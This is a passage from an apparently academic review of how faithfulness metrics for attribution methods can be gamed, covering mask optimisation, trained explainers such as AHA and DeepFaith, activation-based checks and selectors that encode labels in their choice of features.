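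Recent searches on images have the same limitation. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each image into 64 regions and look for the few that best preserve the model's output when everything else is covered. Their method, TRACE, samples sets of regions, keeps the best ones, and samples more often from regions that appear in them. A greedy search then starts from the resulting set to rank all the regions. By default, TRACE optimises only sufficiency. On photographs that the classifier ResNet-101 labelled correctly, starting from this set raised insertion AUC from 0.841 to 0.848 but also raised deletion AUC, where lower is better, from 0.130 to 0.142. On a second classifier, CLIP RN101, insertion rose from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion from 0.046 to 0.072. The rankings became better at identifying regions sufficient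 for the prediction but worse at identifying necessary ones.

Gu and colleagues also tested TRACE on questions that two vision-language models had answered wrongly about an image. When they covered everything except the regions TRACE had picked, the models answered correctly in 94% and 96% of cases. However, TRACE appears to search for a masked image on which the model gives the right answer, and the test then shows the model that same masked image. The high repair rate is therefore good evidence that the search works, but much weaker evidence about why the model went wrong on the full image.

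### Turning the metric into a training loss

Ranking 64 regions greedily takes about 4,000 runs of the model per image, while a trained explainer needs only one pass. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train such an explainer, AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), directly on the insertion and deletion metrics.

Their main obstacle is sorting. Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the scores, so a slight change to one score usually changes nothing, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. AHA replaces the hard sort with a soft one (the Gumbel-Sinkhorn method), in which every region holds a share of every rank. It compares each region's score aᵢ with evenly spaced target positions pⱼ that run from 1 for first place down to 1/K for last place among K regions:

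Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

It then adds random noise so that training explores different orders, and divides the result by a temperature τ that sets how soft the sort is. Finally, it exponentiates the values and alternately rescales the rows and columns until each row and column sums to about 1.

Suppose two regions score 0.9 and 0.6. With τ = 0.05 and no noise, the first region gets a 95% share of first place. If the second region's score rises to 0.65, that share drops to 92%. A hard sort would give the first region 100% both times.

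Training then goes as follows:

1. The explainer gives every pixel a score, and AHA averages the scores within each cell of a grid.
2. The soft sort ranks the cells. Adding up each cell's shares of the first k places gives a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. The masks fade the top cells out of the image for deletion, or into a blank image for insertion, at 16 values of k.
4. The classifier, which stays fixed, processes the faded images. The loss is deletion AUC minus insertion AUC, and its gradient passes back through the classifier to the explainer.

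This is nearly the quantity that Zhou and Shah searched for, with the sign reversed. But the explainer now receives gradients from inside the classifier, which can lead it to patterns that change the classifier's confidence for reasons unrelated to the picture. Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could exploit fine-grained artefacts that trigger the weaknesses of one architecture. The same risk applies to masks optimised for insertion without constraints.

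They take three precautions. First, they rank whole cells, 8 to 32 pixels wide, so that an isolated pixel can't determine what a mask covers. Second, they randomly change the grid's size and position to keep the explainer from relying on fixed cell borders. Third, they discourage isolated peaks by penalising large differences between the map and a smoothed copy of itself.

These design choices are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. In an ablation, Schinagl and colleagues also trained explainers with fixed grids. The explainer trained with a random grid scored 0.715 on insertion minus deletion, while those trained with fixed grids of 7, 14 and 28 cells a side scored 0.671, 0.698 and 0.710. Varying the grid therefore gained only 0.005 over the finest fixed grid. They don't report results for an explainer trained without the peak penalty or for one trained on single pixels.

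The comparison also uses the wrong measure for testing whether the precaution prevents shortcuts. If an explainer were exploiting artefacts, a precaution that stopped it should worsen its insertion and deletion scores. Better scores with the precaution in place show only that it helps the optimisation. Testing whether it prevents shortcuts would require a measure that the artefacts can't improve.

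### How AHA compares with other methods

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The classifier was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They averaged each result over three ways of filling the removed regions: black, a uniform average colour and a blur. They compared AHA with methods including TIS, which scores patches by removing many subsets of them, and Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA), which optimises insertion and deletion separately for each image. AHA can also train for a few steps on an image before producing its attribution.

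| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop, % (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 | 0.251 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 0.547 |

AHA's most obvious advantage is speed. Without the extra steps, it narrowly beats TIS on deletion but loses on insertion, even though AHA trained on both metrics and TIS on neither. On ConvNeXt, a different type of classifier, AHA scored 0.174 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.275 for Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method. But its insertion score was worse than Grad-CAM's, 0.591 against 0.627, and stayed worse after the extra steps. So optimising a metric directly doesn't guarantee the best score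 on it, because a network that must explain each image in one pass can't fit it as closely as a search can.

The average drop comes from a different test, which scales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. MDA does very badly here. It may have overfitted to insertion and deletion, but the average drop depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. A map with a few very high scores and many low ones darkens most of the image, however good its ranking is. A map that gives nearly every pixel the top score would have almost no drop, but would explain nothing. MDA's 48.7% drop shows that its maps work badly as brightness masks, but doesn't show whether it ranked the wrong patches.

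There is better evidence that MDA's advantage is narrow. MDA beat TIS on insertion minus deletion by 0.624 to 0.565 under its own evaluation protocol, which uses 5,000 images that the classifier labels with high confidence. On the full validation set, TIS won by 0.496 to 0.456 and led with each of the three fills. MDA's lead therefore seems to depend on the selected images or on the blur its protocol adapts to each image. AHA beat MDA under both protocols.

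### How independent are AHA's other checks?

Schinagl and colleagues ran several further tests to show that AHA's results are not just a product of its training objective. One was MAS, a version of insertion and deletion that also takes the size of the scores into account. Another was ROAD, which replaces removed pixels with a less visible fill. For ROAD, they report how much better the classifier does when the least important pixels are removed first than when the most important are. A segmentation test measures how well the map overlaps with hand-drawn outlines of the object.

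| Check | AHA | MDA | TIS | Overlap with AHA's training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS, insertion minus deletion | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 | Removes regions in order of importance |
| ROAD, difference between the two orders | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 | Removes regions in order, with a different fill |
| Segmentation, intersection over union | 0.667 | 0.702 | 0.586 | Removes nothing |

MAS is the metric closest to the training loss, so a good result on it is unsurprising. MAS and the average drop both take the size of the scores into account, but MDA is the best of these methods on MAS and by far the worst on the average drop.

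ROAD is a more useful check because the new fill changes what the classifier receives. AHA still comes first, so its ranking doesn't depend entirely on black, grey or blurred patches, but its lead over TIS is only 0.012. Song and colleagues found that ROAD favours smooth maps, which AHA encourages by penalising isolated peaks.

Segmentation scores don't depend on removal, but they measure plausibility, so a faithful map can score poorly. AHA's explainer also builds on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, which may help it outline objects regardless of what the classifier uses.

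Another of their experiments makes this a real possibility. They took an explainer trained for one vision transformer, ViT-B/32, and used it unchanged to explain ViT-B/16. Insertion minus deletion fell only from 0.715 to 0.650, while MDA's fell from 0.624 to 0.473. Schinagl and colleagues present this as robustness, and it is evidence against the suspicion that AHA exploits the quirks of a single network. But an explainer with no training on ViT-B/16 also scored higher than MDA did when optimising for ViT-B/16. Much of the score seems to come from finding the object, which both classifiers presumably rely on. An attribution should show what is particular to the model, but these metrics reward that very little when most models rely on the same part of the image.

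The white-circle experiment tests this more directly. Schinagl and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses, and the new model recognised sunglasses with the circle 100% of the time. An explainer trained on the original model highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. After up to five training steps against the new model, its map shifted towards the circle. Optimising the metric therefore made an attribution more accurate in a case where the experimenters knew much of the answer. However, they show this only in example images and give no success rate. A circle that the model learned to rely on is also an easy target for a method based on removal, much like Zhou and Shah's clue sentence in one class.

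### Training on ten metrics at once

Optimising many metrics together might seem safer, because a trick that raises one could lower another. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It collects explanations from up to 14 existing methods, removes near-duplicates, and scores the rest on ten faithfulness metrics. It discards any explanation that falls in roughly the worst 13% to 22% on any of the ten. An explainer network first learns to imitate the remaining explanations. Training then shifts towards a second loss, which rewards the network when the total scores it gives to groups of features correlate with the effects of removing those groups.

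Guo and colleagues justify this with a theorem that one set of scores is optimal on all ten metrics. The theorem assumes that some set of scores achieves the best possible correlation for every collection of feature groups, and often none does. It is therefore compatible with the proof by Shanklin and colleagues that faithfulness metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. For example, a review might contain two words praising the acting, *a* and *b*, and two praising the plot, *c* and *d*, and the classifier might stay confident as long as one word of each kind remains. Removing *a* and *b* lowers its confidence more than removing *a* and *c*, so *b* needs a higher score than *c*. But removing *c* and *d* lowers its confidence more than removing *b* and *d*, so *c* also needs a higher score than *b*, which is impossible.

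DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank across the ten metrics on all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but some of its individual results were poor. On retinal scans classified by the network EfficientNet, its average rank among 15 methods was 2.9, but its insertion score was sixth best, at 0.572 compared with the leader's 0.853. The appendix repeats these scores for a different model on ImageNet, which must be a copying error.

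Guo and colleagues also put the rival methods at a disadvantage by allowing LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, only ten altered copies of each input. Their images have 196 patches, so ten copies can reveal very little about any one patch. Hase and colleagues gave the methods they compared equal budgets, which was much fairer to LIME.

Training on the removal effects alone, using only the correlation loss, worked badly. On retinal scans with another classifier, DeiT, it had a deletion score of 0.830, compared with 0.463 for imitation alone and 0.356 for the full method (lower is better). DeepFaith seems to learn mostly from the older methods it imitates, with direct optimisation improving on them only once it has a good starting point.

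Guo and colleagues use the same ten metrics to select DeepFaith's training examples and to evaluate its output, so none of the ten is independent of the training. All of them work by changing or removing parts of the input and measuring how the model responds. The evaluation does use inputs that the explainer hasn't seen, which guards against memorising examples but would not reveal a weakness that the ten metrics share.

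## What can an optimised mask exploit?

A mask that lets each pixel through by a different amount can add patterns to an image as well as remove content. When the fill is flat grey, the mask's own pattern can show up in the image, and an optimiser can give the mask any pattern that changes the classifier's confidence. The masked image can then act as an adversarial example, an image altered to mislead a classifier.

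### Swirls on a cup

Mask optimisation ran into this problem early on. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest deletion that makes a classifier lose confidence. Their method minimises

λ × (amount of the image deleted) + f(masked image)

where λ sets the price of deleting. On a photograph of a cup, the optimiser produced a mask with elaborate swirls along the rim. On another photograph it left a pole standing and put sharp marks in the sky. Both masks made the classifier fail, but neither showed what it had recognised in the first place.

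As precautions, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask by a few random pixels at each step, penalised differences between neighbouring mask values, and optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells before enlarging it. They then simplified the masks into hard-edged shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images with three fills: a constant colour, noise and blur. The classifier's confidence fell quickly with all three, including those the optimiser had not used. A pattern tuned to one fill would probably have failed with the others.

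Smoothing removes detail. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes the maps from a later version of the method as "extremely smooth". Schinagl and colleagues also accept some loss of detail when they rank coarse regions on shifting grids.

Coarse maps are of little use for finding lesions a few pixels wide in an eye scan, one of the applications Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) tested in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their method, FGVis, filters the gradients instead of smoothing. A neuron may respond to the masked image only if it also responded to the original, and no more strongly. FGVis enforces this by discarding gradients at neurons that break this rule.

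Wagner and colleagues tested the filter by optimising masks for results that should have been impossible. For each of 1,000 photographs, they sought a mask that would make the classifier report the class it had ranked least likely. This worked on every photograph with all four networks they tried when the filter was off, and on at most 0.2% when it was on. They then started from an all-black image and tried to produce each of 998 classes in turn, which succeeded for 100% of classes without the filter and at most 0.1% with it.

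The black image serves as a null control. It contains no evidence of an iguana, so the mask must have supplied that evidence. The mask could do this because it blended black with grey separately for each pixel and colour channel. Wagner and colleagues switched off the penalty on mask size for the first test, and apparently for this one too. The results therefore show what an optimiser can do without that penalty, not how often ordinary masks contain invented evidence.

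### Optimising the whole insertion curve

These methods optimise a single mask together with various penalties, so an odd result might come from the metric or from a crude approximation of it. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, removed most of this ambiguity by optimising close to the full insertion curve with no safeguards. Their method is called ensemble quantile optimisation (EQO):

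1. It uses five masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. Each mask α gives every pixel a value between 0 (replaced by the fill R) and 1 (kept).
2. It blends the image x with the fill: x̃ = αx + (1 − α)R.
3. Over 100 steps, gradient descent minimises −s(x̃) + β·|Σα − target area|, where s is the classifier's raw score for the class it originally predicted. The second term holds the mask to its size.
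4. It works from the smallest mask to the largest, and each mask can only add to the one before, as in the insertion test.
5. The average of the five masks is the attribution, so the pixels that entered first score highest.

The fill is a new random solid colour at every step, which stops the optimiser from relying on one background.

On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO reached an insertion AUC of 0.729 with the classifier VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50. The best of eleven standard methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. Semi-transparent masks can't fully explain the lead, because the insertion test shows or hides each pixel completely. The choice of fill doesn't explain it either. When Zhang and Mcmillan generated and scored the maps with a blurred fill, EQO scored 0.888, compared with 0.628 for a constrained version described below.

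EQO's deletion scores were the worst of any method on ImageNet, at 0.185 and 0.207 (lower is better). This is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the insertion score is misleading, because the top regions may be sufficient for the prediction without being necessary, as with TRACE. Deletion isn't reliable by itself either, since integrated gradients had the best deletion scores in the comparison (0.039 and 0.065) and the worst insertion scores (0.098 and 0.154).

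### Where the score comes from

Zhang and Mcmillan repeated the black-image test with EQO, targeting each of the 999 classes that the classifier didn't already predict for black. EQO produced the target class in 92.8% to 100% of cases on five convolutional networks, and in 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. EQO can therefore create evidence, but the test doesn't show how much of the 0.729 came from doing so, because it uses the semi-transparent masks and a real photograph contains genuine evidence that the optimiser can use.

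Their second test compares activations, the values that the network's internal units take, with those in the *clean computation*, which is what the network does with the full photograph. As the insertion test reveals the image, they measure how far the activations in the last feature block are from their clean values. On VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO and between 0.57 and 1.17 for the standard methods. On ResNet50, it was 1.49 for EQO and at most 0.82 for the others.

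They also report cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall size. EQO stands out for the size of the change in activations, but not for its cosine similarity. It scored 0.344 on VGG16 and 0.592 on ResNet50, while integrated gradients, whose maps no optimiser had tuned, scored even lower, at 0.260 and 0.485. Scattered pixels may produce unusual activations however they are chosen.

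The third test asks whether the score depends on the parts of the network behind the original prediction. It works on channels, which are groups of units that each respond to one kind of feature across the image:

1. On the full photograph, find the channel in the last feature block whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence most.
2. Keep that channel at zero, find the next one in the same way, and continue until confidence has halved.
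3. Run the insertion test again with all of these channels at zero.

The result is a ratio:

ρ = insertion AUC without those channels / insertion AUC with the intact network

A high ρ means the score barely depends on the channels that mattered for the photograph. EQO had a ρ of 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison ranged from 0.36 to 0.46. Without those channels, EQO still has an insertion AUC of roughly 0.58 on VGG16, which is higher than any standard method achieved with every channel working.

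As a control, Zhang and Mcmillan removed the same number of randomly chosen channels on VGG16. This barely affected any method, with ρ between 0.99 and 1.00, so the drop for the other methods comes from which channels are missing, not how many. They also tried three layers and three stopping points, and EQO had the highest ρ in all nine combinations.

They interpret the high ρ as rerouting, in which the masked image reaches the same prediction through different feature detectors. But the rerouting may be only partial. The search stops once confidence has halved, so channels that contributed a little to the original prediction stay active. EQO's images produce much larger activations, which may strengthen these channels enough to make up for the missing ones. That would still be a poor account of how the classifier handled the photograph, but the prediction would use some of the same channels.

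The choice of ablation also matters. Zhang and Mcmillan set channels to zero because replacing them with average values sometimes gave ratios above one, but zeroing can itself create unnatural states.

### How much survives the repair

ClipGrad, their repair, keeps the EQO optimiser but filters its gradients. At each step it compares every unit's activation on the masked image with its clean value, and blocks certain changes. There are four main versions:

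- VM (value matching) blocks any move further from the clean value, in either direction.
- IVM blocks only increases above the clean value.
- AVM blocks only decreases below it.
- IBM blocks only the activation of units that were inactive on the full photograph.

VM is closely related to the FGVis filter. The main difference is that when a unit has moved away from its clean value, VM lets it move back, while FGVis blocks every gradient at that unit.

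Most of EQO's lead over the best standard method disappears under these constraints. The lead was 0.242 on VGG16 and 0.283 on ResNet50. IBM keeps 0.079 and 0.060 of that, or about a third and a fifth. VM keeps about a tenth on VGG16 and slightly less on ResNet50. IBM and VM both have better deletion scores than EQO, and IBM's maps lose their structure when Zhang and Mcmillan randomise the network's weights, as they should.

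The constraint doesn't cleanly separate gaming from real improvement. Any constraint gives an optimiser less room, so some of the lost lead may have been legitimate. The surviving lead may reflect a closer fit to the metric as much as a better account of the classifier, because the method optimises insertion and most of its rivals don't.

### Checks that disagree

The results for VGG16 on ImageNet show how much the verdict depends on the choice of test:

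| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Black images turned into the requested class | Squared activation difference | ρ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 94.7% | 3.62 | 0.79 |
| IBM | 0.566 | 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| AVM | 0.557 | 95.2% | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| VM | 0.512 | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| IVM | 0.489 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.477 | not tested | 0.57 | 0.36 |

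AVM does as well as IBM on insertion and ρ, but on black images it does as badly as EQO with no constraint. This is probably because AVM lets activations rise freely. On a photograph, it can raise the score using features that are already there, so the original channels still matter. A black image has no features to use, so AVM switches on whichever ones raise the score for the requested class.

The failure therefore shows that AVM can produce false evidence, but its ρ suggests that it mostly doesn't when real evidence is available. Users still have good reason to avoid AVM, because photographs with weak evidence for a class fall between these two cases.

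The behaviour also varies by network. AVM turned only 0.1% of black images into the requested class on ResNet50, but 20.7% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it also matched the clean activations more closely than any other method tested, so a ranking based only on activation similarity would have put it first.

Passing the black-image test means less for the other three versions than it seems to. VM keeps activations near those of the unmasked input, so when that input is black, it keeps them near the activations for black. The constraint therefore almost requires a pass. Passing confirms that the filter works but is little evidence that VM's maps of real photographs are right.

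ρ stops being useful on DeiT-Small, where Zhang and Mcmillan masked the image patches that supported the clean prediction instead of removing channels. EQO scored 0.453, which is worse than VM (0.397) but slightly better than two existing methods, AttnLRP (0.467) and SLOC (0.462). This test alone would not have shown anything unusual about EQO, even though its insertion AUC was 0.844 and SLOC's was 0.596.

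One explanation is that masking patches tests where the evidence is, not how the network processes it. EQO could draw its patterns on the same patches that the classifier originally used. Transformers can also compensate for missing parts. *GIM* (2025) describes this *self-repair* in language models. When several positions carry similar information, removing attention to one shifts weight to the others, and the output hardly changes. A score that barely changes under ablation may therefore reflect a backup that the network always had.

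### Is the clean computation the right standard?

Activation similarity, ρ and ClipGrad all use the clean computation as the standard. But hiding half of a photograph has to change what happens inside the network, even if the explanation is perfect. Zhang and Mcmillan accept this and say their measures can rank methods but can't certify one, because nobody knows how much deviation is too much.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine the same difficulty with direct edits to a network's internal state. They find that common kinds of edit often produce states unlike any that occur naturally. Some of these deviations are harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the deviation v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Others are "pernicious",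 because they activate a hidden pathway that natural inputs never use. You can't tell which kind a deviation is from its size.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created test cases with known answers by planting extra pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an edit to the model's internal state could activate them. One task was to make a model continue a sentence about a king with *she* instead of *he*. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

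They then tried to detect those edits from how unnatural the edited state looked. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Zhang and Mcmillan use a slightly different test, which compares activations late in the network rather than at the point of the edit. A distance measured in later layers did better, but not consistently.

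The best-performing test was a causal one, in which Liu and Chen forced later units back into their normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual units out of range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual. ClipGrad also constrains units one at a time, so it may also miss unusual combinations.

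Their experiment supports the suspicion that optimisers readily use shortcuts that exist. When they trained an edit by gradient descent on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through planted pathways of the kinds that push units out of range. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard edits relied on out-of-range activity, although this check would have missed nearly all unusual combinations. These results don't show that usable shortcuts are common. EQO has far more freedom than an edit along one internal direction, because it sets a value for every pixel in five masks.

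On GPT-2, Liu and Chen also added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, much as ClipGrad restrains EQO. The share of successes that came mainly through planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The model's own mechanism could evidently achieve almost the same success rate. EQO, by contrast, lost most of its lead under ClipGrad, which suggests that maps closer to the clean computation can't reach scores like 0.729, at least with this optimiser.

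Grant and colleagues, like Liu and Chen, stress that whether a deviation is harmful depends on the claim being made. If EQO finds a scatter of pixels that makes VGG16 output "sea lion", those pixels are sufficient for that output, however they produce it. An engineer testing how easily someone could fool the classifier would want to know about them. But presenting them as the reason VGG16 recognised the sea lion in the original photograph would be a false explanation.

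## How can a trained explainer hide the answer in its choice of features?

Some explainers train together with a network that predicts the label from the features they highlight, and the two can develop a code. The explainer works out the label from the full input, then highlights a feature that stands for that label, even if the feature is irrelevant to it. Researchers call this *encoding*.

### A full stop for positive, a comma for negative

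The design has two parts. A *selector* reads the whole input and picks a few features, and a *predictor* has to name the label from those features alone. Training rewards both of them for correct predictions. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits Lei and colleagues with the first version for text, in 2016, where the selected words serve as the rationale. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examine two later versions, L2X and INVASE, which also work on images and patient records. INVASE in effect maximises

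average of [log q(y | selected features) − λ × number of selected features]

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label y, and λ is the price of selecting a feature. L2X sets a limit on the number of features instead of charging for them.

Selecting words before making a prediction is attractive because the predictor can't use a word it never receives. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, but the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole input, and its choice of words can convey information that isn't in the words themselves.

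Hsia and colleagues give an example with punctuation. Suppose that half the reviews in a dataset are positive, and that every review contains both a comma and a full stop, as in "A brilliant, moving film." and "A dull, lifeless film." The selector reads the whole review, highlights the full stop if the review is positive, and highlights the comma if it is negative. The predictor learns to answer "positive" when it receives a full stop. Then

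P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 0.5

P(positive | the selector highlighted the full stop) = 1

If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor is also right every time. The rationale is as short as possible. Sufficiency measured with this predictor would be a perfect 0, because the predictor receives the same full stop with or without the rest of the review. But a reader who sees the highlighted full stop learns nothing about why the review counted as positive.

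### Why joint training favours the code

Jethani and colleagues prove that a code like this is the best solution under fairly common conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes each selected feature, then the highest-scoring selector never picks more than one feature. It can assign each class its own position and highlight the one that matches the input's class. A selector that highlights the actual evidence might need several words to convey the sentiment of a review, and would be penalized for each of them.

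The selector can hide the answer in its choice of features even when labels are noisy. Ten features allow 1,024 different selections, so the choice can also convey how confident the prediction should be. An image with hundreds of pixels allows vastly more selections.

The proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not reach. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how a code might start to form. They trained a selector on beer reviews without rewarding it for correct predictions, so it picked an essentially random 10% of each text. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little real sentiment. The high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, which suggests that the predictor had memorised accidental patterns rather than learned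 a working code. But in normal joint training, the selector would be rewarded for producing those patterns and could learn to produce them more reliably.

Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, indicates whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray will be more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to highlight, and highlight nothing else. The predictor can then infer the relevant information about troponin from which image it receives, so troponin never appears in the explanation even though it mattered for every patient.

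Not every trained explainer can hide the answer in its choice of features. AHA, which Schinagl and colleagues trained on insertion and deletion, works with a fixed classifier, which can't learn a new code. Other explainers learn to copy the scores of a slower attribution method. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows that these can simply be inaccurate. In one negative pizza review, the trained explainer missed the words "not amazing", which the slower method had picked out, and wrongly included "Better than".

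### An evaluator that never learned the code

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues pass the highlighted features to a different predictor. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, trains on inputs with each feature kept or hidden by a coin toss. These random selections contain no information about the label, so EVAL-X has no code to learn and can only learn to predict the label from the visible features.

ROAR instead retrains the model on each method's own masked inputs. *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that this can reward methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features, a leak that ROAD tries to prevent.

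Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, which trains its selector with a predictor that learns only from random selections. As a control, they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimiser and the same kind of penalty on the number of features but trains the selector and predictor jointly. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they got these results:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
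|---|---|---|
| L2X, selecting one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's predictor named the digit from a single pixel with 96% accuracy, close to the 97.8% of a model that saw the whole image. When EVAL-X predicted from the same pixels, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. That drop doesn't prove by itself that L2X hid the answer in its choice of pixel, because EVAL-X trained on images with about half of their 784 pixels visible and would almost never have seen a single pixel alone. But one pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy, so L2X must have been encoding the digit in which pixel it chose.

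Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X suggests that most of REAL-X's advantage comes from separate training, but Jethani and colleagues tuned the penalty per selected feature for each method, and BASE-X's was twice as high. However, REAL-X should do well on EVAL-X because it trains with the same kind of predictor that EVAL-X uses to score it.

Data with known answers provides a more independent check. Jethani and colleagues generated three datasets with eleven features, where the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time, while the other three methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. But REAL-X also picked more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

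On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the highlighted regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29. These rankings measure plausibility, but they suggest that REAL-X highlights regions with real diagnostic information.

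### Choosing words to suit the verdict

EVAL-X catches the full stop because a full stop doesn't predict anything. Hsia and colleagues got around this with a code made of words that do predict the label. They tested two schemes on the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, using a classifier that was 92.5% accurate.

The word-ratio scheme counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. For a new review, it gets the classifier's label and highlights the words most typical of that label compared with the other one. EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate with one highlighted word, 83.7% with 10, 89.4% with 20, and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% from the classifier's accuracy as detection, so the scheme went undetected with 10 or more words.

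Their other scheme gets the classifier's label, then queries the evaluator, EVAL-X, to find any word that makes it output the same label. Someone with access to EVAL-X's weights can match the classifier's accuracy with a single word. To test the scheme without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 80.0% with ten highlighted words, at which the scheme would count as detected, and 91.0% with 100.

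Both schemes work because EVAL-X tests whether the highlighted words indicate the label, and the schemes use the label to select words that indicate it. If the classifier labelled a review negative only because the text included a one-star rating, the word-ratio scheme might still highlight *dull* and *lifeless*, because its selection doesn't depend on what the classifier used.

How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. The word-ratio scheme picks out words associated with positive or negative reviews, which is useful to someone studying the data. Jethani and colleagues are mostly interested in this use, since they ask which features predict the label in the data. But an auditor who wants to know how a particular classifier reached its decision learns almost nothing from the scheme, and EVAL-X scores don't reveal this.

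### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, propose a definition that covers both the full stop and the well-chosen words. They treat an explanation as a pair, made up of the selected positions v and the values a found there. Let E = 1 when the selector picks exactly those positions. The method encodes if, for some of the explanations it produces,

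P(y | values a at positions v, E = 1) ≠ P(y | values a at positions v)

In words, you can predict the label better if you know that the selector chose these features than if you only know what the features are. For the full stop, the label's probability is 1 if you know the selector chose it and 0.5 if you don't. A selector that always picks the same positions can't encode the label, because its choice never varies.

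One of their examples resembles what Hsia and colleagues did. In it, a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." *Terrible* is a stronger sign of a bad review than *not great*, so a selector that has processed the whole sentence can highlight *terrible* to encode its prediction, even though the word describes the reviewer's day.

Puli and colleagues then define two standards for an evaluator. It detects encoding *weakly* if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. It detects encoding *strongly* if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every explanation that does. They test several evaluators against these standards on a simple case that works like the troponin example. The case uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a with probability 0.9, and otherwise it copies b with probability 0.9. An encoding selector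 reads c and reveals only the coin that the label copies.

ROAR gives this selector the best possible score because, once the copied coin is removed, the other two contain no information about the label. FRESH, which Puli and colleagues describe as cutting the selected features out instead of masking them, fails in the same way, so neither method detects encoding even weakly.

EVAL-X does better. Its score is the average log-probability that it gives to the correct label. If EVAL-X sees coin a alone, it doesn't know whether the label copies a or b, so it predicts a match with probability 0.7. The label actually matches the revealed coin 90% of the time, so the score is

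0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

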